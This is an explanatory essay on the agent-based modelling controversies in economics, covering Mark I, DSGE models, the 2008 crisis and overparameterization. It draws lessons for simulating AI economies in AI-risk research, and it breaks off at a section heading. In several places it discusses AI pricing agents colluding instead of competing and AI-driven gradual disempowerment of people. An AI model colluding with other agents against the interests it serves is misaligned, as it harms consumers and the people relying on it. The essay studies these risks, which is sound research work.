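# Lessons from the agent-based modeling controversies in economics for AI risk simulation

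## Agent-based models and simulated AI economies

An agent-based model (ABM) is a computer simulation in which many individual agents follow rules and interact, producing an aggregate outcome. In economics the agents are usually households, firms, banks or traders. Economists began simulating individual firms and households in the late 1950s. They have argued for decades about how far to trust the results, and more sharply since the 2008 financial crisis.

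Researchers who worry about advanced AI now use agent-based models too. They build AI-economy simulations, in which AI agents trade, work, set prices or allocate resources, to learn what kind of economy results. Often a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) makes each agent's decisions, where an economist would have written a short rule. Economists aimed their objections at simulated people who follow simple rules. When the agents are AI systems, some of those objections may be weaker and others stronger. Judging which requires some understanding of how the models work.

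### The parts of a model

*Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, Axtell and Farmer's survey of some sixty years of agent-based modelling, lists the usual components of a model. Each agent has a state, such as a household's savings and its current employer. It also has behavioural rules, which can be as loose as "seek greater utility" or as exact as "lower prices by 5% if inventory exceeds target levels". An interaction structure determines whom each agent deals with, such as its neighbours on a grid, its links in a network, or a few shops picked at random. An updating scheme determines who acts when.

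Most models also use random numbers, which come from a pseudo-random number generator. The number that starts the generator is called the random seed. The same seed and starting states reproduce a run exactly, so modellers repeat the simulation with many seeds and look at the spread of outcomes.

The program typically calculates aggregates from the agents instead of setting them with an equation. To find the unemployment rate, for example, it counts the agents without jobs.

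The best-known example in economics is Thomas Schelling's 1960s model of residential segregation, which he first worked out by moving coins around a board. In the version that Axtell and Farmer reproduce, equal numbers of red and blue agents live on a 50-by-50 grid. An agent is content if at least three of its eight neighbours share its colour, and a discontented agent moves to any square where it would be content. The agents eventually sort themselves into large blocks of a single colour, even though none of them prefers this to a more mixed grid.

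### One quarter in a toy economy

Mark I, a small model by the economist Domenico Delli Gatti and collaborators, has firms, households and a bank. Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues (2013), in *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models*, recoded it and took it apart. Firms make a single good that nobody can store, and every firm pays the same fixed wage. The program tracks each firm's price, production, sales, cash and debt, and each household's savings and employer. A period corresponds roughly to a quarter of a year. At the start of it each firm compares last quarter's sales with its output, and its own price with the average:

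| | Price above average | Price below average |
|---|---|---|
| Sold everything | Raise production | Raise price |
| Has unsold goods | Cut price | Cut production |

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make one unit each. Last quarter it sold all 100 units at a price of 1.02, when the average price was 1.00. The table has it raise production, and the size of the step is partly luck:

new target = last production × (1 + γ × ξ)

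Here ξ is a random number between 0 and 1, and γ is a fixed number, typically a few percent. If γ is 0.05 and ξ is 0.6, the target becomes 103 units, which takes 103 workers. At a wage of 1, the firm needs 103 in cash. It has 95, so it needs a loan of 8. The bank quotes an interest rate that depends on the firm's debt relative to its cash, and the firm decides how much to borrow at that rate. If it borrows only 5, it can pay only 100 workers and does not expand.

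Then firms hire, produce and pay wages, and households shop with a fixed fraction of their savings. *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model* (Terry-Doyle and Barrett, 2025) describes this shopping in a larger model of the same family. Each household visits a small random selection of firms, which is more likely to include large ones, and buys from the cheapest first. Since no household sees every price, some firms sell out while others are left with unsold goods. At the end of the quarter the firms do their accounts. A firm that cannot cover its payments leaves the market, its workers lose their jobs, and the banks absorb its unpaid loans. A new firm replaces it at the start of the next quarter.

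The modeller has to choose the order of these events, and more than one order is defensible. In Mark I, the bank lends before firms pay wages. In Terry-Doyle and Barrett's model, the credit market opens after shopping ends.

After many such quarters, the simulated economy behaves in ways that nobody wrote into the rules. Gualdi and colleagues raised the bank's baseline interest rate step by step and found a tipping point. Unemployment is low below that rate, but production and demand collapse above it. This happens because expensive credit holds firms back when they want to expand but doesn't slow them when they want to cut back. The researchers caution that their claims concern the models they study and need not apply to economic reality.

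### How an equilibrium model differs

An equilibrium model of the same economy would start from what each household and firm wants. The economist assumes that each does the best it can, then solves for the prices and wages at which everyone's plans are consistent and no one wants to change them. In the simplest versions, one "representative" household stands for all households, and the price is the same everywhere. In the textbook solution, no firm is left with goods it expected to sell.

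An equilibrium model's solution describes a resting point but not how an economy would get there. This is Epstein's main complaint in *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science* (2006). A proof that some arrangement is a Nash equilibrium (no one gains by changing only their own strategy) arguably explains why the arrangement persists once it exists, but not how anyone arrived at it. An agent-based model may also settle close to an equilibrium, but only if the agents' rules lead it there, and it may never settle.

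The advantage of simplifying an equilibrium model enough to solve it on paper is that the solution shows how the answer depends on every parameter at once, whereas a simulation gives answers only for the settings that somebody ran.

### What a run proves

Axtell and Farmer call the result of a single model run a "sufficiency theorem", a term from 1972 work by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research. It has the form S′ = B(S, N), meaning that if agents start in states S and follow behaviours B, they will be in states S′ after N interactions. The run proves the theorem, but only for one set of starting states and one random seed. Repeating the run with other starting states and seeds makes the result more general.

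Epstein argued that every computation corresponds to a logical deduction, even in a model with random draws, because the underlying generator is deterministic. A batch of runs with different seeds is then "a distribution of theorems". His motto for the field, "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence", goes back to his complaint about equilibrium proofs. He holds that an explanation of a pattern must show how a population of differing agents could arrive at it with nobody directing them.

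Growing a pattern in a simulation shows that the rules are enough to produce it, but the motto does not imply that they explain it. Epstein calls such rules a candidate explanation, which may be a weak one. His example is Barnsley's fern, a mathematical procedure that plots a very convincing black spleenwort. Unlike a real fern's growth, the procedure starts with the tip, then draws a few outer branches and eventually part of the root before returning to the tip.

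Schelling's model has the same limitation. Axtell and Farmer compare its segregated grid with a map of Buffalo, New York, based on the 2010 census, and point to the broad similarity. This makes mild preferences about neighbours a possible explanation for the pattern in Buffalo, but discriminatory mortgage lending could produce much the same map. Deciding between the two requires evidence of how households in Buffalo came to live where they do, which more runs of the model cannot provide. If a model's rules cannot generate the pattern, they can be ruled out as an explanation, though it can be hard to tell which of the many rules caused the failure.

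### Parameters, calibration, validation and stylised facts

A parameter is a number that the modeller fixes before the run, such as γ or the fraction of savings that households spend. The version of Mark I that Gualdi and colleagues used has ten parameters, and it is one of the simplest.

Calibration means choosing parameter values so that the model's inputs or outputs match data. A modeller might take the spending fraction from a household survey, or adjust γ until simulated unemployment fluctuates about as much as real unemployment.

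Validation means testing whether a model represents the real system well enough for its stated purpose. *Agent-Based Modelling* (2020), an overview written with disease modelling in mind, distinguishes input validation, which checks whether the assumptions are realistic, from output validation, which compares the results with observations. Barnsley's fern, a computer-generated fractal, passes output validation because it looks like a real fern, but it fails input validation because the rules that generate it don't describe how ferns grow.

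A stylised fact is a broad empirical regularity that modellers expect a model to reproduce. Share prices, for example, make extreme moves far more often than a bell curve implies. *Adaptive Agents and Data Quality in Agent-Based Financial Markets* (2023) validates its simulated stock market against stylised facts rather than the full record of orders, and notes that the choice usually depends on which data are available.

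Axtell and Farmer distinguish agent-based models by how closely they are meant to match data: some only illustrate a mechanism, some reproduce aggregate data, and some fit individual behaviour to data on individuals. They consider work of the last kind to be at an early stage. A simulation of an economy full of advanced AI agents can currently do little more than illustrate mechanisms, because no such economy exists to measure.

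### Why people concerned with AI risk want simulations

The stability of labour's share of national income is one of the economist Nicholas Kaldor's original stylised facts. In the United States, the share has stayed near 60% for over a century. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from that figure in *Gradual Disempowerment* and worry that it may not hold.

They argue that markets serve people reasonably well because people do most of the work and most of the buying (consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP). If AI systems become cheaper and better at nearly all cognitive work, firms that keep humans in charge would lose to firms that do not. Most money would then no longer go to workers, households would have less to spend, and firms would produce for whoever did have money. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to look after their citizens. Since economic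 power shapes politics and culture, people would lose influence there as they lost wealth.

This drift can occur even when every AI system does exactly what its owner specified, so Kulveit and colleagues argue that methods for aligning individual systems are insufficient. They call for research on multi-agent dynamics at the scale of a civilisation, including where the tipping points lie beyond which people could not recover their influence. Testing one model at a time could not locate those points, and neither could historical data, since every economy so far has depended on human labour.

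*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from less sweeping premises. Developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although these systems will soon interact. The report names three ways a group of agents can fail: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal get in each other's way; conflict, where their goals differ; and collusion, where they cooperate when they should compete, as sellers in a market should. A group can fail in all three ways even if each agent in it is well-behaved. Two agents that faithfully serve owners with opposed interests may still come into conflict, and an error that is tolerable in one agent can compound as it passes through a network.

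The report therefore recommends more open-ended simulations of how such populations behave, and studies of how well the simulations match real deployments. *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, a follow-up post by a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes a more ambitious proposal under the heading "Simulating entire civilizations". Experiments with hundreds of interacting agents are already possible, and the post suggests using them to study how ideas spread among AI systems and whether groups of these systems can escape bad but stable arrangements.

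Current simulations are still limited. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses groups of five agents to study whether safety can be a property of the institutions that agents build for themselves. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) review existing systems, some with as many as 10,000 agents, and argue that none is yet a society in their sense, which requires independent objectives, shared rules, autonomy and scale together.

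The case for simulation also assumes that the future will contain many AI systems of comparable strength, which not everyone in AI safety believes. If one system quickly pulled far ahead of the others, its goals would matter much more than market dynamics. Even in a world of many systems, results from short, simple experiments may not carry over to a long and complicated reality.

### Agents that stand for people and agents under test

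A language-model agent in a simulation can represent either a human or the kind of system that someone would deploy. The researcher has to show very different things in the two cases, even if the software is identical.

*Diagon* (2026) lists many studies that place language models in economic roles designed for human participants, including experiments with *homo silicus*, a language model that stands in for the human subject. Researchers who want to learn about people from such studies need to argue that the model decides as a person would. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, do not think the field has done this. A model playing a cautious saver can talk convincingly about saving while following the wrong decision process, because many different rules produce equally plausible talk. Small changes to the wording of the role can then shift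 the results. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a systematic review of such simulations, also found validation to be a key weakness and suggests that opaque language models may make it harder.

A simulation can also test whether shops that hand their pricing to a particular language model would end up keeping prices high. In this second case, unlike the first, the simulation contains the object of study, because the researcher can put that same model into the simulated market. It no longer matters whether the model behaves like a human shopkeeper. If it is oddly generous by human standards, the deployed version presumably will be too.

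Some recent work takes this as its starting point. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) gives agents limited resources and a need for energy to keep operating, then studies the economic relations they form rather than how well they imitate human strategies. Lee and colleagues also want AI societies studied in their own right. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) moves closer to reality by describing "sandbox economies" of deployed AI agents. Some of these economies could be sealed off from the human economy for safe experimentation, which would make them hard to distinguish from simulations.

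Even when a simulation runs a real AI agent, the market rules, customers and flow of information around it are still modeled, and Li and Tao warn that such surroundings can drive collective outcomes more than the agents do. The agent itself is the one being studied only to the extent that its underlying model, instructions and tools match those in deployment. A simulation whose "AI firms" are a few lines of programmed rules contains none of the AI agents being studied.

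Many questions about AI risk require a simulation that includes both AI systems and people. A study of collusion among pricing agents probably needs only crude simulated customers. Gradual disempowerment is harder to simulate because it depends on how workers, consumers and voters respond as their income and influence shrink. A simulation of it could include the actual AI systems, but the people would still be simulated.

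## The dispute with equilibrium economics before and after 2008

Most economists who model a whole economy use a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, the standard equilibrium model in academic macroeconomics and at central banks, rather than an agent-based model. Agent-based modellers have long defined their method in contrast to DSGE, and many of them took the 2008 financial crisis as proof that they had been right. The crisis exposed serious faults in DSGE models but provided much less evidence about agent-based ones.

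### What a DSGE model assumes

"Dynamic" means the model runs through time, in practice over an endless future. "Stochastic" means random shocks hit it, such as an unexpected rise in costs. "General equilibrium" means the economist solves for all markets together, so a change in wages also affects what households buy and what firms charge.

The smallest version in common use has three equations:

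output gap = expected output gap − σ × (interest rate − expected inflation − natural rate)

inflation = κ × output gap + β × expected inflation + cost shock

interest rate = natural rate + φ₁ × inflation + φ₂ × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds the level it would reach if prices adjusted freely, and the natural rate is the interest rate at that level of output. The first equation describes households, which spend less now when borrowing is expensive. The second describes firms, which raise prices faster when demand is strong or when they expect inflation. The third is the central bank's rule for setting the interest rate.

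Suppose a shock adds one percentage point to inflation, and everyone knows it will last only one quarter. Expected inflation and the expected output gap are then both zero. With σ = 1, κ = 0.1, φ₁ = 1.5 and φ₂ = 0.5, the three equations have only one solution, with inflation at 0.91%, output 0.91% below normal, and the interest rate 0.91 points above the natural rate. The model economy moves to these values immediately, without firms having to discover that their prices were too high, as they do in Mark I.

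The earliest DSGE models, from the 1980s, had no role for the central bank. In these "real business cycle" models, a recession was the economy's efficient response to adverse technology shocks, so a government that tried to smooth it out made people worse off. *On DSGE Models* (Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt, 2018) defends the approach as a whole but recounts how economists lost confidence in this version. Evidence on individual households contradicted the assumption that everyone can borrow and insure freely, and the models could not explain why hours worked fluctuate so much. Economists kept the framework and added prices and wages that adjust slowly.

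The model that Christiano and Eichenbaum published with Charles Evans in 2005 became the core of the leading pre-crisis versions. It has one representative household. Firms can change their prices only when a random draw allows it, which happens every 2.3 quarters on average in a later estimate. In US data, consumption rises gradually after an interest-rate cut, but in the simplest models a household jumps to its new level of spending immediately. The three economists therefore assumed that the household forms habits, so that the more it consumed in the past, the more it values consuming now.

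Economists had good reasons to accept assumptions like these. The large models of the 1970s rested on statistical relationships between aggregates, which could break down when policy changed (the Lucas critique). A DSGE model starts from preferences and technology, which policy is less likely to alter. Because the household's preferences are explicit, economists can also compare policies by how well off they leave the household, not only by how much they raise output. Anton Korinek, a critic who builds DSGE models himself, counts this among their benefits in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Matching the Moment, But Missing the Point?*.

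The models are also compact, since the same few rules apply in every period, and easy to compare. An economist who adds a borrowing limit to the standard model can switch it off to show what difference it made. Christiano and Eichenbaum rely heavily on this openness in their defence of the models. They argue that critics can find a suspicious assumption quickly, and that economists improve the models by answering these criticisms.

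### Four problems that agent-based modellers listed themselves

Agent-based economics had few of these advantages, as its practitioners knew. In *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (2006), Fagiolo, Windrum and Moneta asked why mainstream economists had accepted parts of the agent-based critique and added learning or limited rationality to their own models, but had not changed their methods. They attributed this partly to a perceived lack of robustness in agent-based modelling, and described four problems that modellers had discussed at two meetings the year before.

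The field had no shared core models. To explain how a new technology spreads, for example, some researchers borrowed models of collapsing sand piles, while others used evolutionary games or social networks. Fagiolo and colleagues wrote that "nobody knows" how these models relate to one another at a deeper level.

Results were also hard to compare, because researchers seldom tested two models of the same phenomenon against each other. They checked each one separately against a few stylised facts, which is a weak test when the facts are vague and the model has enough adjustable parts to produce almost any output. For example, if ten models all generate fat-tailed share returns, matching that fact doesn't help researchers choose among them.

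Agent-based modelling also lacked standard techniques. DSGE modellers learn in graduate school how to solve and estimate their models, but agent-based modellers had not agreed on how and when to vary a model's parameters, what to do when its long-run behaviour depends on how it starts, or even how much real time one simulated step represents.

Finally, modellers disagreed about whether matching data should be the main ground for accepting a model. Those who accepted this test still had to decide which facts to match and how far to trust them. For instance, a distribution of firm sizes describes a state that an economy settles into but contains little information about how it got there, so a model can match the distribution for the wrong reasons.

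Fagiolo and colleagues also defended agent-based modelling. They argued, following the historian Thomas Kuhn's account of science, that a new approach needs a period of disagreement before it can settle on common methods. They also pointed out that equilibrium modellers have trouble with data, which often fail to determine a DSGE model's parameters. Equilibrium economists, however, shared a common model, which agent-based modellers lacked.

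### What the crisis seemed to show

Monetary economists were confident in 2007. Frederic Mishkin, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, wrote that monetary policy rested on a core set of "scientific principles". In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and the worst recession since the 1930s followed.

Critics traced the failure of DSGE models to their assumptions, beginning with the single household. If one family owes another 100, their net debt averages zero, so a model with one average household contains no debt between them and nobody who could default on it. The economist Alan Kirman had argued since well before the crisis that a group need not react to a policy as any one sensible person would. A representative household can even prefer an outcome that every household it represents would reject.

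Critics also objected to how the models were usually solved. Before the crisis, economists generally used linear approximations, in which doubling a shock exactly doubles its effect. These are accurate for small disturbances around a normal state, but bank runs do not scale this way, because little happens until lenders lose confidence and then they all withdraw their money at once.

Korinek also criticizes how the models were tested. Economists typically checked whether a model reproduced the variances and correlations of ordinary business cycles. He argues that a good model of financial crises might well fail that test, because crises are rare and have different causes.

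Policymakers were unhappy too. In *Reflections on the nature of monetary policy non-standard measures and finance theory*, a speech he gave as president of the European Central Bank, Trichet (2010) said that "in the face of the crisis, we felt abandoned by conventional tools". He and his colleagues had relied instead on their own judgement and on histories of earlier crises. He thought agent-based modelling deserved attention because it drops the assumption that people optimise and allows more complex interactions between them. A year earlier, the economist Duncan Foley and Doyne Farmer, who later co-wrote the survey of the field with Axtell, had argued more directly for agent-based models in *Nature*.

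*Neoclassical influences in agent-based literature* (Brancaccio, Gallegati and Giammetti, 2021) lists Trichet's speech among the works that challenged mainstream economics, but Trichet also said that central banks did not need to throw out their DSGE models. He concluded that relying on a single tool is dangerous, and he wanted to add agent-based modelling, behavioural economics and better theories of how people form expectations.

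Others wanted to abandon DSGE models after the crisis. They thought patching them was like adding epicycles to Ptolemy's astronomy, an attempt to save a theory whose central assumption was wrong.

### The equilibrium side's reply

Christiano and colleagues concede the most damaging charge, that DSGE models did not show the US economy was becoming vulnerable to a financial crisis. They write that "this criticism is correct", but add that almost nobody else saw the vulnerability either. Most academics, regulators and practitioners had not noticed how large the shadow banks had become. Shadow banks lend without the protection of deposit insurance or the central bank.

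They reject the claim that pre-crisis models ignored finance. Several included obstacles to borrowing, but these made little difference to the results. This seemed consistent with experience, since the stock market crash of 1987 and the end of the technology boom in 2001 had only minor effects on the wider economy. The account is historically fair, but it is also worrying, because it means that careful attention to post-war data led economists to play down financial problems shortly before the 2008 crisis. An agent-based modeller who relied on the same data could have made the same choice.

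After the 2008 crisis, economists built DSGE models that can produce a financial crisis. Christiano and colleagues illustrate Mark Gertler and Nobuhiro Kiyotaki's model with an example in which shadow banks hold long-term assets worth 120 and owe 100 in short-term debt, which they need their lenders to keep renewing. If every lender refused at once, the banks would have to sell their assets at fire-sale prices, but they would still raise more than 100, so a run cannot start.

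Then house prices fall and the assets are worth 110. The banks are still solvent, with 10 to spare, but a fire sale would now bring in only 95, which is less than they owe. A lender who expects the others to withdraw should now withdraw too, and if all of them expect it, the banks fail. A modest loss has made a collapse possible, and the collapse is an equilibrium because each lender is acting sensibly given what the others do.

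One weakness of the model, as Christiano and colleagues point out, is that the people in it know what can happen in a crisis and how likely it is, although real crises of this size come two or three times a century. Epstein's complaint about equilibrium models also applies, because this one does not explain how lenders come to expect a run. Gertler and Kiyotaki assume that the probability of a run rises with the losses that lenders would suffer.

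Economists also began to replace the single household. In the standard model, an interest-rate cut works mainly by leading the household to spend now instead of later. Evidence on real households suggests that this effect is weak, partly because many cannot borrow. In a newer model by Greg Kaplan and colleagues, households have different incomes and many face borrowing limits. A rate cut first affects the few who can easily shift their spending. Most of the effect comes afterwards, as other households and firms respond to the extra demand.

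Christiano and colleagues finally appeal to what they call the market test. Federal Reserve staff use DSGE models to work out alternative scenarios before interest-rate meetings, and the European Central Bank, the International Monetary Fund and several other institutions also use them. This is good evidence that policymakers find the models useful, but weaker evidence that the models are right, since central banks were already using them when they failed to foresee the crisis.

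The defence of DSGE models went too far in places. In an earlier draft, Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt (2017) called them "the only place that we can do experiments", although economists can also run experiments in agent-based models. By 2018 the wording had changed to "the leading tool". In a post excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, Noah Smith also objected to their description of critics as "dilettantes", since one of those critics, Korinek, builds DSGE models for a living.

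One of Korinek's objections still holds after the reply. To match the fall in employment during recessions, modellers commonly assume that people are about ten times as willing to change their working hours as data on individuals suggest. A model that needs this assumption has been "bent" to fit the aggregates, much like the 1970s models that DSGE economists set out to replace, and is no longer based on how people behave.

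### Why 2008 did not vindicate agent-based models

There are two gaps in the argument that agent-based models are a better guide than DSGE models because DSGE models assumed equilibrium and failed, while agent-based models do not assume it.

The equilibrium assumption may not be why economists missed the crisis. If they missed it because they left out shadow banks, an agent-based model without shadow banks would have missed it too. Mark I has a single bank, so it could not have shown a run spreading from one lender to another, however realistic its households and firms. Gertler and Kiyotaki's model is an equilibrium model, and it does include a run.

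Another problem with the argument is that the crisis tested DSGE models but mostly left agent-based models untested. It would count in favour of agent-based models only if they had made it look more likely in advance than DSGE models did. Since 2008 researchers have built agent-based models with asset bubbles and chains of failing banks, but they already knew what they had to reproduce, as did the economists who added bank runs to DSGE models. An event that both kinds of model can reproduce afterwards is weak evidence for choosing between them, and the flexibility that Fagiolo and colleagues worried about makes success in hindsight even easier.

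People will be tempted to make the same mistake with AI. If standard economic models turn out to be badly wrong about AI's effect on wages, for example, that will be evidence for a particular simulation of AI agents only if the simulation made the actual outcome look likely beforehand.

The crisis does support Trichet's more modest conclusion that a central bank with several kinds of model is more likely to have at least one that includes whatever goes wrong next. That is a reason to develop agent-based models, though not to believe any particular one.

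### Where agent-based economics stands now

In 2006 Fagiolo and colleagues mentioned the view that agent-based models merely complement standard economics, and doubted that agent-based economists would share it. Two of the most prominent, Axtell and Farmer, now do. In their 2025 survey in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, they call the method, with a few caveats, "a complement rather than a substitute" for conventional modelling. Where the two compete directly, they expect evidence to decide, and they write that the time has come to start accumulating it, implying that there is not yet enough.

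Agent-based and equilibrium economists were never as divided as their polemics suggest. Brancaccio and colleagues examined 90 of the most-cited papers on agent-based economics and found the influence of mainstream theory in 61% of them, though less after 2008. Their definition of influence is broad and includes papers that treat an ideal equilibrium as a point of reference, even if the agents in them never reach it. Still, the finding suggests that many economists who simulate agents have not rejected equilibrium economics entirely.

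Agent-based modeling is not widely used in mainstream economics. Axtell and Farmer describe its use in economic and financial policy as modest so far, whereas in epidemic control it has become standard. The successes they report are mostly in finance. For example, the managers of the NASDAQ stock exchange used an agent-based model to study the effects of quoting prices in decimals before they made the change.

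Some central banks have taken an interest in agent-based models. Economists at the Bank of England built one of the UK housing market and used it to study limits on large mortgages. The Bank of Canada has published CANVAS, an agent-based model of the Canadian economy that its staff helped to develop. But publishing a research model does not mean that a bank relies on it to set interest rates, and the Bank of Canada also continued to develop DSGE models.

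*Why Agent-Based Modeling Never Happened in Economics*, a 2022 post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day by an economist who has built agent-based models, gives several reasons why the method has stayed marginal. In sociology or anthropology, an agent-based model was often the first chance to state a theory formally, but economics already had many formal models and so had less to gain. Enthusiasts then produced more writing about the method's promise than useful models. Weak papers were also easy to write, because a student can learn the basic software in a week. The economist reviewed at least 100 papers in five years and isn't sure that any were good. Many described their results at length but barely explained their models' rules.

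These are one person's recollections, and the economist concedes that the better papers may have gone to other reviewers. The economist gives most weight to a change in economics as a whole. By about 2010, economists were earning their reputations by measuring causal effects in real data, and agent-based models rarely produce predictions that are easy to test this way. This explains why theory in general lost prestige, but not why DSGE models, which are also theory, kept their place in central banks. Part of the reason is probably that DSGE models had, from the start, a common method that universities could teach and institutions that had already invested in it.

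Economists have made some progress on shared models. Brancaccio and colleagues describe three established families of agent-based macroeconomic models, one of them from Delli Gatti, who also worked on Mark I. Each family has produced a series of related papers, so later work can build on earlier work. But Axtell and Farmer still list creating community models, which many groups maintain and use together, as an unsolved challenge. They compare economics with weather and climate research, where two US centres that maintain such models receive about $240 million a year in federal funds, while the National Science Foundation's entire economics programme receives about $30 million.

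### Do AI-economy simulations share any models?

AI-economy simulations look more like agent-based economics in 2006 than like DSGE modelling. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* and *AI Agent Economics*, for example, have no equivalent of the three-equation model that both could start from. A finding about cooperation among the five agents in the first paper has no obvious counterpart in the energy-limited world of the second. If the two disagreed, a reader could not easily tell whether the cause was the agents, the resources or the rules of exchange.

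The parallel is incomplete, however, because researchers on different platforms can use the same language model. Two agent-based economists who simulate a shopkeeper usually write different rules for it, but two teams studying AI shopkeepers can use the same language model, so that only the surroundings differ. If the model colludes with its competitors on one team's platform, the other team can check whether it also does so on theirs.

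Using the same language model won't by itself make results comparable, because Li and Tao's warnings about wording and surroundings still apply. Developers also replace their models often, so a later team may be unable to get the version an earlier team tested.

It would also be unwise for everyone to adopt a single platform. Macroeconomists had a common framework in 2007, and its leading versions gave little weight to the part of the financial system that failed. If all AI-economy simulations shared one market design, they could all miss the same danger. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, climate research groups keep their own models but evaluate them in a common exercise to see where the models disagree and whether they are improving. Builders of AI-economy simulations could do the same with a few standard markets, without first agreeing on how to model the rest of the economy.

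## Overparameterization and results that depend on arbitrary choices

Every agent-based model has numerical parameters, like Mark I's ten, and non-numerical design choices, such as the order of events. A model is overparameterized when it has so many adjustable parameters and design choices that it can reproduce almost any pattern. Reproducing a particular pattern is then weak evidence that the model is right.

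### Why a good fit can be weak evidence

A straight line has two parameters, a slope and a height, so we can draw one through any two points. Fitting two points is therefore no evidence that the underlying relationship is straight. A third point on the same line is evidence, because the line could have missed it. Similarly, a match with data supports a simulation only to the extent that the simulation could have failed to match.

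Stylised facts are often easy for a model to match. For example, "unemployment falls when vacancies rise" specifies only the direction of a relationship. Suppose a wrong model has a one-in-ten chance of showing that pattern at any given setting of its parameters. A modeller who tries 50 unrelated settings has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one that works, and a reader who sees only that one will think the match is stronger evidence for the model than it is.

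A model's failure to match the data isn't decisive either. Fagiolo and colleagues connect this to the Duhem–Quine thesis in philosophy, which holds that no test bears on a single hypothesis alone. If a model of bank runs produces no runs, the theory may be wrong or the modeller may have given the banks too much cash, so the modeller can keep the theory and reduce the cash.

Even two parameters are enough to cause trouble. Let x(t) be how far output is above normal in quarter t, and suppose that

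x(t) = ρ × x(t−1) + shock

Here ρ is the share of last quarter's deviation that persists, and the shocks are random with variance σ². In the long run the variance of x is the same every quarter. Call it V. Then V = ρ²V + σ², which gives V = σ²/(1−ρ²). Two quite different economies can have the same variance:

| | ρ | σ² | Variance of x | Long-run effect of a permanent push of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
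| Economy A | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 |
| Economy B | 0.8 | 0.36 | 1 | 5 |

The last column describes a policy that adds one unit to output every quarter. In economy A, output rises by 1 in the first quarter. In the second, half of that increase persists and the policy adds another unit, so the total increase is 1.5. It then grows to 1.75 and approaches 2. In economy B, the increase is 1, then 1.8, then 2.44, and it approaches 5. If the policy is worth its cost only when it raises output by at least 3, it is worth adopting in economy B but not in economy A, and we can't tell from the variance of output which model to believe.

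Infinitely many such pairs exist, because any ρ from 0 to just below 1 fits if σ² = 1−ρ². The effect of the push is 1/(1−ρ), so it can be any number from 1 upwards. At ρ = 0.99, it is 100.

A modeller can tell the economies apart by also checking the correlation between one quarter's output and the next, which equals ρ. In economists' terms, the variance alone does not identify the parameters, but the variance and the correlation together do. But in a simulation with dozens of parameters and no formula for its output, the modeller usually doesn't know which settings are equivalent or which extra statistic would separate them. Many popular stylised facts, such as the distribution of firm sizes, also fail to identify the parameters on their own.

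### Sims's worry about imperfect rationality

Equilibrium models have parameters too, but their builders have less freedom in specifying behaviour. Once an economist has specified a firm's goals and constraints, the assumption that the firm optimises determines what it will do. An economist who drops that assumption has to choose a rule, and the number of possible rules is unlimited. In the Mark I model, a firm with unsold goods and an above-average price cuts its price, but it could just as plausibly wait for two bad quarters before cutting, copy its most profitable rival, or forecast demand from the past year's sales.

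Assuming that agents optimise gives modellers a single rule for behaviour, and dropping that assumption leaves them with endlessly many to choose from. If each modeller picks a different rule, their results are hard to compare, and any of them can try another rule when the first gives an unwelcome answer. Economists call this problem the "wilderness of bounded rationality" and usually trace the worry to Christopher Sims.

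The worry is fair, but it doesn't show that optimisation is the better assumption. Models that share one rule are comparable, but the rule can still be wrong. Optimisation determines a household's behaviour only after the economist has chosen its preferences, and economists choose those partly to fit the data, as they did when they gave the representative household habits. Fagiolo and colleagues also count perfect rationality among the assumptions that its users never test empirically.

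Evidence about real people can narrow the choice as well. Axtell and Farmer point to laboratory and field experiments as a basis for behavioural rules. If people in experiments forecast prices by extrapolating from the last few, a modeller has a reason to prefer that rule. But such evidence rarely covers every rule in a large model, so the modeller has to guess the rest.

### The cost of trying everything

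A modeller can try every setting and report how often the result holds only if the model has few parameters. Ten parameters with ten possible values each give ten billion settings, and running each one once, at one second per run, would take about 317 years.

A thousand processors would cut that to about four months. But results also vary with the random seed, and 30 runs of each setting would take the same processors nearly ten years. An eleventh parameter would multiply the time by ten.

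Changing one parameter at a time requires about a hundred settings instead of ten billion, but it misses the effects of combinations. For example, a simulated economy may collapse only when interest rates and firms' debt are both high. A modeller who starts with both low and raises only one of them will never see that collapse. Modellers use better methods for choosing settings when they fit parameters to data, but these too examine only a tiny part of the possible combinations.

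### Timing, matching and networks

All ten billion settings belong to the same program, and a different program could be equally reasonable. Fagiolo and colleagues therefore ask modellers to check whether the result still holds when they vary the order of events, the statistical distribution of the random shocks, and the level of aggregation, as well as the parameters and starting conditions.

Timing alone can change an outcome. For example, two neighbouring shops might each want to match the other's hours when only one of them opens late. If both decide at the same moment, they swap hours every day, but if one decides first, it matches the other and neither changes again.

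The result of a famous simulation of the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on whether the players updated simultaneously. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May placed players on a grid, where they all simultaneously copied their most successful neighbours. Clusters of cooperators survived indefinitely. A year later Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance let the players update one at a time, and cooperation died out. Nowak, May and a colleague then showed that cooperation can survive one-at-a-time updating too, but only for some payoffs.

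Matching rules determine who meets whom. In Terry-Doyle and Barrett's model, for example, shoppers favour large firms, but a modeller could instead have them return to the shop they used last quarter or go to the nearest one. Favouring large firms helps those firms grow, so a researcher who used this rule to explain why a few firms dominate a market would have assumed part of the answer.

The choice of network raises the same issue. A bank failure spreads differently when each bank lends to a few others at random than when every bank lends through one large bank. Six such choices with two options each make 64 different programs, each with its own ten billion settings.

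### Rebuilding and describing a model

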